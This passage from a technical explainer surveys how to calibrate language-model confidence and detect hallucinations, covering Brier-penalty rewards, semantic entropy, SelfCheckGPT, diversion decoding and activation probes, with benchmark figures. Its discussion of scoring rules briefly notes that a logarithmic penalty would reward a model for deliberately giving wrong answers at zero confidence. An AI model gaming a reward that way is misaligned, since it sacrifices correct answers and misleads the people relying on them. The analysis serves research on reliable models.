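Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot correct every pattern of error. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a DPO-trained model from 0.195 to 0.113, while fine-tuning with a calibration term in the loss reduced it to 0.024. Training on the calibration term alone brought the ECE close to zero but lowered accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing. This is possible because a model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

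Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the original confidence to the observed accuracy, so it can also shift confidences up or down. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied it to labels for social science data. On a humour-rating task, it cut the ECE of GPT-5-nano's stated confidence from 0.270 to 0.008, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.130. The adjusted confidences were right on average but did little to distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, so the Brier score fell only from 0.320 to 0.233, not much better than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

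A more fundamental fix is to make the training reward depend on the model's stated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this ordinary reward on HotpotQA, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model got 63% right, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as for a model with that accuracy that always states 100% confidence.

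Their alternative subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. The slope of this expression in $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected reward is highest when $q=p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A score is called a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

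At $q=p$ the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the model's expected reward. Some proper scoring rules lack this property when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns exactly 0.

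The Brier version does not teach a model not to guess birthdays it doesn't know, because an invented date with a confidence of 1/365 still has a slightly positive expected reward. The reader would at least see the low confidence.

On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1%. Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 without this analysis. Training on maths problems lowered the ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10.

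The improvement shrinks outside the training task. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another. Adding a round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before the maths training reduced the calibration error on other tasks to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, from 52.5% with ordinary training.

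Later work suggests that a single calibration fix may not work throughout a model's reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. After distillation, confidence was fairly informative before the model began to reason, but later, wrong chains of reasoning could have higher confidence than right ones. Filtering by confidence at that point made the results worse.

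### Calibrated, but no help in finding the errors

A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Kalai and Vempala use this example, and the same problem arises with birthdays. Suppose a model names a date for each of the 100 people, gets the 80 known ones right and states 80% confidence every time. Its ECE is about zero, but the reader still can't tell the 80 true dates from the 20 invented ones. If users ask mainly about those 20 people, the model is no longer calibrated either, because it still states 80% confidence while most of its answers are wrong.

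The HotpotQA results show how far calibration and separation can diverge in practice. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
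| Stated, after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 63% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The probe has a far lower ECE than the token probabilities, but it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is no better than that of the constant 63%. The token probabilities are much too high, but they rank the answers best. A developer could lower them with a rescaling that preserves their order, and the AUROC would stay at 0.72 because it depends only on that order. For the same reason, such a rescaling can't improve the probe's AUROC.

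GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence has the same weakness as the probe. Replacing its usual 98% with 82% would make it nearly calibrated on the audit's questions. But when the evidence was buried, 118 of the 123 answers with a stated confidence were in the top confidence group, including 22 of the 26 wrong ones. Checking the five less confident answers would have caught only four of the 26 errors.

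## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

A model that states 98% confidence in nearly every answer may still give a different answer when someone asks the same question again. Anyone who can query the model can check for this variation without seeing its token probabilities.

Suppose a model has no evidence about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Ten independent answers will then all be different about 88% of the time. If the model instead gives the right date a probability of 0.95, at least nine of ten answers will agree 91% of the time. Disagreement therefore suggests that each answer was drawn from a wide distribution. Agreement shows only that the model strongly favours one answer, which may still be false.

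The two best-known sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, compare what the answers mean. Comparing their exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

### How to compute semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1. Generate one more at a temperature of 0.1, which serves as the model's actual answer.
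2. Group the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" by itself entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
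4. Compute the entropy over the groups $C_i$:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\ln P(C_i).$$

A long answer has a low probability simply because it has many tokens, so the third step uses the average log probability per token instead of the total. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. Their simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, takes $P(C_i)$ to be the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

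Take ten answers, each worded differently. If every wording counts as a separate outcome with probability 0.1, the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, whatever the answers mean. If all ten mean the same thing, there is one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of four, three and three, it is

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.3\ln 0.3)=1.09.$$

Ten different meanings would again give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The true entropy of an even spread over 365 dates is 5.90, so the estimate is much too low, but it still puts the invented birthday at the suspect end of the scale. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, in which 1.09 becomes 1.57, so a developer who takes a threshold from a paper should check the base.

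### The original tests

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 across six open models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and simple maths problems. The models answered in one sentence. They did not see the passages that accompany some of the questions, because with those passages they made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference.

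Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, so grouping by meaning added about 0.10. P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer, reached 0.698, even though the prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. A classifier trained on the models' activations reached 0.687. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

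A paragraph is harder to check, because two biographies of the same person may differ without contradicting each other if one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

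One test applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. But once the most suspect fifth of the claims was discarded, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The sample is small, and the procedure requires a lot of computation, since a biography with about seven claims needs some 130 extra answers. Most of the procedure's errors came from generated questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

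### SelfCheckGPT

An earlier method, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), scores each sentence of a passage directly against other samples from the same prompt. The researchers drew 20 samples per passage and tested five measures of how far these supported each sentence, including word counts, text similarity and automatically generated quiz questions. The two best measures used a language model or a natural language inference model to judge support.

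The first asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and averages the replies, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The second uses the inference model's raw scores for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$, and averages this quantity over the samples:

$$\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}.$$

The formula leaves out the model's third label, neutral. If a sample doesn't mention the fact, the inference model might give neutral 0.96, contradiction 0.03 and entailment 0.01. The score would be 0.75, although the sample provides almost no evidence about the sentence.

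For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging sentences at random would give an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.73. The language-model and inference-model versions both scored 0.93, and the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 0.88. These scores can't be compared with the 0.790 for semantic entropy, which is an AUROC. Many of the passages were entirely invented, which makes the task easier. When Manakul and colleagues left those out and looked only for entirely false sentences, the language-model version scored 0.53, against 0.30 for random flagging.

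Its passage scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so comparing samples was useful but less accurate than checking against evidence.

Semantic entropy gives a question the same score whichever answer the reader sees, while SelfCheckGPT scores the answer itself. Suppose nine of ten samples name Canberra as Australia's capital and one names Sydney, but the reader is shown Sydney. The semantic entropy is only 0.33, which wrongly suggests that the answer is reliable. SelfCheckGPT would compare "Sydney" with the samples and find that nine of them contradict it. Farquhar and colleagues largely avoid this problem by showing the low-temperature answer, which usually comes from the largest group.

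### Results on newer models

Both methods look weaker in more recent tests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question. The AUROC figures below are averages over the question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
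| SelfCheckGPT with an inference model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

Perplexity performed close to chance on claims from biographies, but here it did better than either sampling method. This is probably because many of these questions have short or multiple-choice answers, so the tokens that state the fact make up most of the answer. On the Qwen3 models, asking the model about its own answer worked best, which Farquhar and colleagues had thought possible for more capable models.

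The number of samples, the questions and the labelling all changed along with the models, so the fall from 0.790 to about 0.6 cannot be attributed to newer models alone. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that detector scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Test conditions matter a good deal even when the models are equally old. In a separate 2026 experiment on two Llama 2 models, from a family that Farquhar and colleagues had used, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.72 on trivia.

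*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on 17 tasks. It measured self-consistency, the extent to which sampled answers agree. This uses the same kind of evidence as semantic entropy. With a small or moderate number of samples, self-consistency separated right from wrong answers less well than the models' stated confidence did. Combining the two signals with just two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and the combination beat either signal alone even when that signal had many more samples. The benefit was greatest in mathematics.

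### Samples, temperature, judge and cost

Taking more samples makes it less likely that a fairly stable error will escape detection. If a model gives a false answer with probability 0.5, five samples will all repeat it 3% of the time, and ten will do so 0.1% of the time. With a probability of 0.9, the figures are 59% and 35%, and even 20 samples will all repeat the error 12% of the time. Each additional sample helps less than the last. In one comparison by Manakul and colleagues, cutting the samples from 20 to four lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

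Sampling at too low a temperature hides the model's uncertainty. For two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. Too high a temperature makes even well-supported answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues found that their results were not particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. A product can show its usual low-temperature answer and draw separate samples for the check.

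Either a general language model or a smaller inference model can judge whether answers are equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for single sentences because it agreed well with human raters, and DeBERTa, a much smaller inference model, for the short answers about biographies. Answers can also be compared using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual encoder and groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This is quick, but it can group answers that are similar without being equivalent. For example, "She was born on 3 July" and "She was born on 15 June" differ only in the date, so a threshold could easily put them together.

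Ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one answer, and more if each sample includes a long chain of reasoning. A server can generate them in parallel, so the user need not wait ten times as long. Grouping the ten answers by meaning then takes 18 checks if they all mean the same (nine comparisons in two directions) and up to 90 if they all differ. SelfCheckGPT's language-model version needs even more, with 160 calls to the judge for a passage of eight sentences and 20 samples. One way to reduce the computation is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer.

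### Diversion decoding

A developer can also try to force a different answer instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) record the model's greedy answer and then ask the question again. At each step, the algorithm picks the most probable candidate for the next word that doesn't make the new answer too similar to the first. It stops if no candidate qualifies.

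The model kept returning to "Paris" when that answer was blocked, at one point writing "Par-ee". When "Mississippi" was blocked as the answer to a question about Prohibition, it switched to "Utah" after two rejections. A classifier turns such behaviour into a score using six features, including the number of rejected words and their probabilities.

Abdeen and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,300 trivia questions and tested it on 3,600 others from the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.747 for Llama 2 7B and 0.785 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy. Diversion decoding generated a median of 3.6 times as many tokens as the original answer, while semantic entropy with ten samples generated about ten times as many.

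The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Its classifier was trained on labelled questions like those in the test, whereas semantic entropy uses no labels, and nobody checked how well the classifier works on other subjects. Abdeen and colleagues also didn't run semantic entropy with only four samples, which would have taken about as much computation as diversion decoding.

The labels are crude as well. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By that rule, "15 July" would count as correct when the reference was "3 July", because one of its two words matches. The method also requires the model's token probabilities and has been tried only on short factual answers. For now, it suits developers who run an open model and have labelled questions from their own field.

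### Where sampling misleads

When a question has several right answers, correct replies can look like guesses. If ten replies to "Name a river in France" name the Seine four times, the Loire three times and the Rhône three times, the semantic entropy is 1.09, the same as when ten replies about a person's birthday are split four, three and three between invented dates. Developers who control the wording can solve this by rewriting the question so that it has one answer, but users often ask open questions.

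The algorithm can also group answers wrongly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm made two groups and flagged a correct answer. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which joins two answers if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would group the two BSkyB answers together, but it could also group answers that conflict. If "1998" is the first answer in a group, "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998" can both join it, even though they contradict each other.

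Long answers make two-way entailment even less reliable. In tests by Li, Fang and colleagues on maths problems with written-out working, semantic entropy scored close to chance for both Llama models, at 0.51 and 0.52. SelfCheckGPT with an inference model scored 0.81 and 0.77 on the same samples. Semantic entropy probably did badly because two solutions rarely entail each other in full even when they reach the same result, so nearly every sample forms its own group. Comparing only the final results would avoid this.

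Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, also note that grouping answers by meaning is unstable when the answers differ in length. They group answers using several signals and vary the wording of the question as well as the random sampling, and they report better detection on two question sets. Rewording the question could expose an error that depends on one phrasing, but not a misconception that the model repeats under every phrasing.

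No grouping rule can detect a falsehood that appears in every sample. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a Wikipedia-based set. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a true answer the model gives every time. The share of hallucinations that semantic entropy misses must be at least that high, since a falsehood repeated in different words also scores zero.

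Even so, identical false answers explain less than half of the detector's shortfall. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.705 for this model on the same question set, 0.295 short of perfect. Identical false answers make up 12% of all hallucinations, so they can lower AUROC by at most 0.12. The rest of the shortfall must come from other false answers that varied too little and from true answers that varied too much.

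*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two candidate tokens with scores of 20 and 18 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 5 and 3. It discards the overall level of the scores, which may also carry information about uncertainty. The paper reports significant improvements over semantic entropy, but the method requires access to the logits, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely have.

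Post-training may make repeated errors more common by narrowing the range of answers. In the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues found overconfident, sampled answers agreed with each other more often than the models' accuracy warranted.

Li, Dai and Li tried to widen the range again by fine-tuning models on several wordings of each correct answer, then training them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. They wanted true answers to vary only in wording and false ones to start varying in meaning. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.732 to 0.839. But ordinary fine-tuning, which didn't encourage variety, had already raised it to 0.803, so about two thirds of the gain may have nothing to do with variety. For Llama 3 on the same questions, ordinary fine-tuning made no difference, and the full method raised the AUROC from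 0.778 to 0.810.

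## Reading warning signs from the model's internal activations

When a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A developer who runs the model can also examine its internal activations as it produces a single answer. These activations may differ between true and false answers even when the wording gives no sign of an error.

### How to build a probe

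A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. The lists along the way are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. Building one takes five steps:

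1. Collect the model's answers to questions of the kind it will face.
2. Label each answer as right or wrong.
3. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest classifier is linear. Its estimate of the probability that an answer is false is

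$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model computes $h$ anyway, so the score adds almost no cost.

A probe must be tested on answers it wasn't trained on, because it can fit its training answers without learning to detect hallucinations. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, enough to separate 1,000 labelled answers perfectly even if the labels are random. The test answers must also belong to new questions. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers to each question. If a developer puts a random three quarters of such answers into the training set, a question has a 94% chance of having answers in both the training and test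 sets. The probe can then score well by recognising questions that the model usually gets wrong. Splitting by answer instead of by question raised the AUROC of two detectors by between 0.02 and 0.13.

Performance also depends on the layer. When Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier per layer on Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC on one set of questions was 0.77 before the first layer, 0.88 a little past the middle and 0.83 at the end.

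### From whole statements to single names

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote an early paper on the method, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they fed a model true and false statements on various topics, one at a time, and trained a small neural network on the model's activations. The model was reading the statements rather than writing them, so the result did not show that a probe could catch the model's own mistakes.

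Later studies probed answers that models write themselves. Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that the signal concentrates in a few informative tokens, so a probe that reads the wrong token can miss it. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained semantic entropy probes to predict how widely sampled answers would vary in meaning, which removes the need for reference answers. The developer samples repeatedly only while building the probe, and afterwards needs only one answer. The probes performed almost as well as the sampling method. Like that method, they should also miss falsehoods that the model always repeats.

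A long answer can contain thirty true details and one invented one, so a detector needs to check it in smaller pieces. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as the model writes it. The work concentrated on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the entities in thousands of long answers and searched the web for evidence of each.

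Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the only error may be the last two digits. Training therefore starts by using the score of every token and gradually shifts to using the highest score within each entity. Only one token in an invented entity then has to score high, while every token in a genuine one has to score low.

These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column adds adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's own weights.

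| Test material | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and maths results are encouraging because the training data contained no medical or maths test material. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, semantic entropy and the linear probe performed equally well on maths, and plain token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia. The probes' advantage is clearest in long answers. Adapters can change what the model writes, but on the 8B model, a penalty for departing from the original output kept the change close to zero, and detection still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

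On long factual answers, the best probe for the 70B model found 72% of invented entities at a setting that also flagged 10% of genuine ones. A text with 50 genuine names, dates and citations would produce about five false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance not good enough for production use.

The probe was trained and tested on Claude's labels, which are sometimes wrong. A person checked the labels of 50 entities and agreed with 84% of them. In texts with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. An entity also counted as invented if the search found too little information to decide. A real but obscure person can therefore get the same label as a fictitious one, so the probe may partly be detecting obscurity. The method also does not directly target false relations between real things, such as a real person placed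 in the wrong city.

### Patterns that mark a name as familiar

A probe can predict errors without showing how they arise. To find out whether a model uses some part of its activations, researchers have to change that part and see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for activation patterns that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. After asking Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, they labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each pattern was active on the two groups.

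One pattern was active on known names and another on unknown names, across all four types of name. The unknown-name pattern was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

The team then added the unknown-name pattern to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter model. The model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Deleting the pattern from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name pattern led the model to invent details about a fictitious player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The added patterns were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so the deletion is better evidence of what the model does in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

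The interventions also suggest how the patterns work. Some parts of the model copy facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear. Adding the unknown-name pattern made these parts draw less on the name, and adding the known-name pattern made them draw more on it. The patterns that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused what pretraining had already produced.

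Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic give a similar account, in which the model refuses by default and familiarity switches the refusal off. If that is right, hallucination is most likely when a question is about someone whose name is familiar but about whom the model has learned little, because the name alone switches off the refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a pattern that is active just before some wrong answers. In a small Gemma model, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The evidence for this pattern is correlational, whereas the evidence linking the familiarity patterns to refusal comes from interventions.

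### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons that predict hallucination. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output, and Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of them. The team measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the tokens of its answer, then fitted a linear classifier to these measurements with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

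In each of six models, a classifier using fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons correctly labelled 70% to 84% of trivia answers as hallucinated or not. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons labelled 56% to 68% correctly. Although trained only on trivia, the classifiers using selected neurons also beat the random ones on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, their accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 51% achieved with random neurons.

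Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, abandon a correct answer when challenged and carry out harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance and that hallucination is one form of it. The interventions support a link with compliance, but none of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. The evidence linking the neurons to factual errors is therefore still mostly correlational.

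Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked, with AUROC for Gemma between 0.63 and 0.97 depending on the questions, but the choice of neurons was less stable. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had left out, so it could have picked those instead. With a different penalty, the classifier selected mostly different neurons and kept at most a quarter of the original set. The information seems to be spread over many neurons that vary together.

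When Cavus and colleagues switched the neurons off, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, although removing a cause of hallucination ought to help. They counted refusals as incorrect, so the drop could have occurred because the model complied less and refused more.

They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. This gives clean labels, but every answer to a question then has the same label. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything wrong in the answer.

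### FLaG and LOTUS

Two detectors from 2026 try to get more out of the activations than a single weighted sum can. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, start from the idea that hallucinations have several causes and leave different traces. Their detector combines activations from the question and the answer with seven simpler measures, including token probabilities and the length of the answer. It compares this evidence $x$ with 64 learned groups. Each group $g$ has its own linear score $s_g$, and the detector weights the groups by how well they match the answer, $\pi_g$:

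$$s(x)=\log\sum_{g=1}^{64}\pi_g(x)\,e^{s_g(x)}.$$

A higher score means the answer is more likely to be true. Averaged over four sets of questions, FLaG had an AUROC of 0.76 on Llama 3 8B and 0.74 on Qwen2.5 7B. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method came second, at 0.73 and 0.70. With only one group, FLaG's AUROC on Llama fell to about 0.73, so its extra evidence alone gave no advantage over the 2023 method, and the gain came from the grouping.

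The gain is modest and was measured with only one random seed. On trivia, semantic entropy, a sampling method, equalled FLaG for Llama. On questions about a supplied passage, measuring how similar the wording of the sampled answers was did better than FLaG, scoring 0.79 against 0.75.

LOTUS, the detector by Sharma and colleagues, condenses the large volume of activations before classifying them. It summarises each of nine middle layers across all the tokens of an answer, recording the highest values, the upper and lower ends of the range, and the changes from one layer to the next. It then compresses these summaries to 896 numbers, without using labels, and passes them to an ordinary classifier. On two models and four sets of questions, LOTUS beat HARP, which reads only the final layer, in all eight comparisons, by 0.07 on average. It beat ACT-ViT, which uses a larger neural network to read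 many layers and tokens, in six of the eight, though some of those wins were practically ties. ACT-ViT did better on trivia, the largest set.

With a full training set, a standard compression method and the best single layer were each about as accurate as LOTUS with its special compression. But LOTUS has to learn only about 1.2 million parameters for the compression, instead of roughly 50 million, and it was sometimes more accurate when labels were scarce.

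Comparing the two papers' scores would be the mistake that Belikova and Rykov warn against. Both papers tested Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, where LOTUS had an AUROC of 0.88 and FLaG 0.73. But both also tested perplexity on trivia with the same model, and Sharma and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.75, while Ye and colleagues report 0.53. Such a wide gap for the same method must come from the answers and the labels. Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and labelled them by textual similarity to a reference. Ye and colleagues used one answer per question and had a large model judge it, after finding that the judge agreed with a person on 99 of 100 answers and a similarity measure called BLEURT on only 65.

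### Do models "know" when they are wrong?

A probe could reach an AUROC of 0.9 by detecting something that goes along with false answers, such as an obscure subject, a difficult question or a certain style of reply. The score therefore doesn't prove that the model's activations encode whether its answer is false, though it is often treated that way.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model's activations represent truth or only the use of a learned association. For example, Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago. A model may use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but also to say falsely that he was born there. A probe should tell these two answers apart if activations represent truth, whereas the answers should look alike if activations represent only the use of the association.

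The team gave two models more than 12,000 sentences to complete and sorted the wrong answers by intervention. They stopped the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error was "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". An invented birthplace for an unknown person would typically be unassociated. The researchers then trained and tested probes on each kind of error separately, always against correct answers:

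| Signal (AUROC) | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Llama 3 8B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

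Page views, in the last row, contain no information about the model's calculation, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. The probes can still be useful, because a model learns more about popular subjects, and a probe may measure that learning more directly. But the result supports the conclusion of Cheang and colleagues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. Activations show much less about whether what it recalls is true, though the best probe still beats chance on associated errors, with a score of 0.69.

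Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects, which users presumably ask about most. The test is limited to sentence completion in two fairly small models. Its cut-off is also a limitation, because it selects the errors that rely most on the subject's name, and those are likely to resemble correct recall most closely.

Sharma and colleagues provide evidence that a probe can detect more than the subject or difficulty of a question. They compared right and wrong answers only within the same question, so subject and difficulty couldn't distinguish them. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5 on this measure. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, LOTUS fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and HARP from 0.78 to 0.68. Part of their original performance had come from identifying questions the model tends to get wrong, but LOTUS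 kept most of its margin above 0.5.

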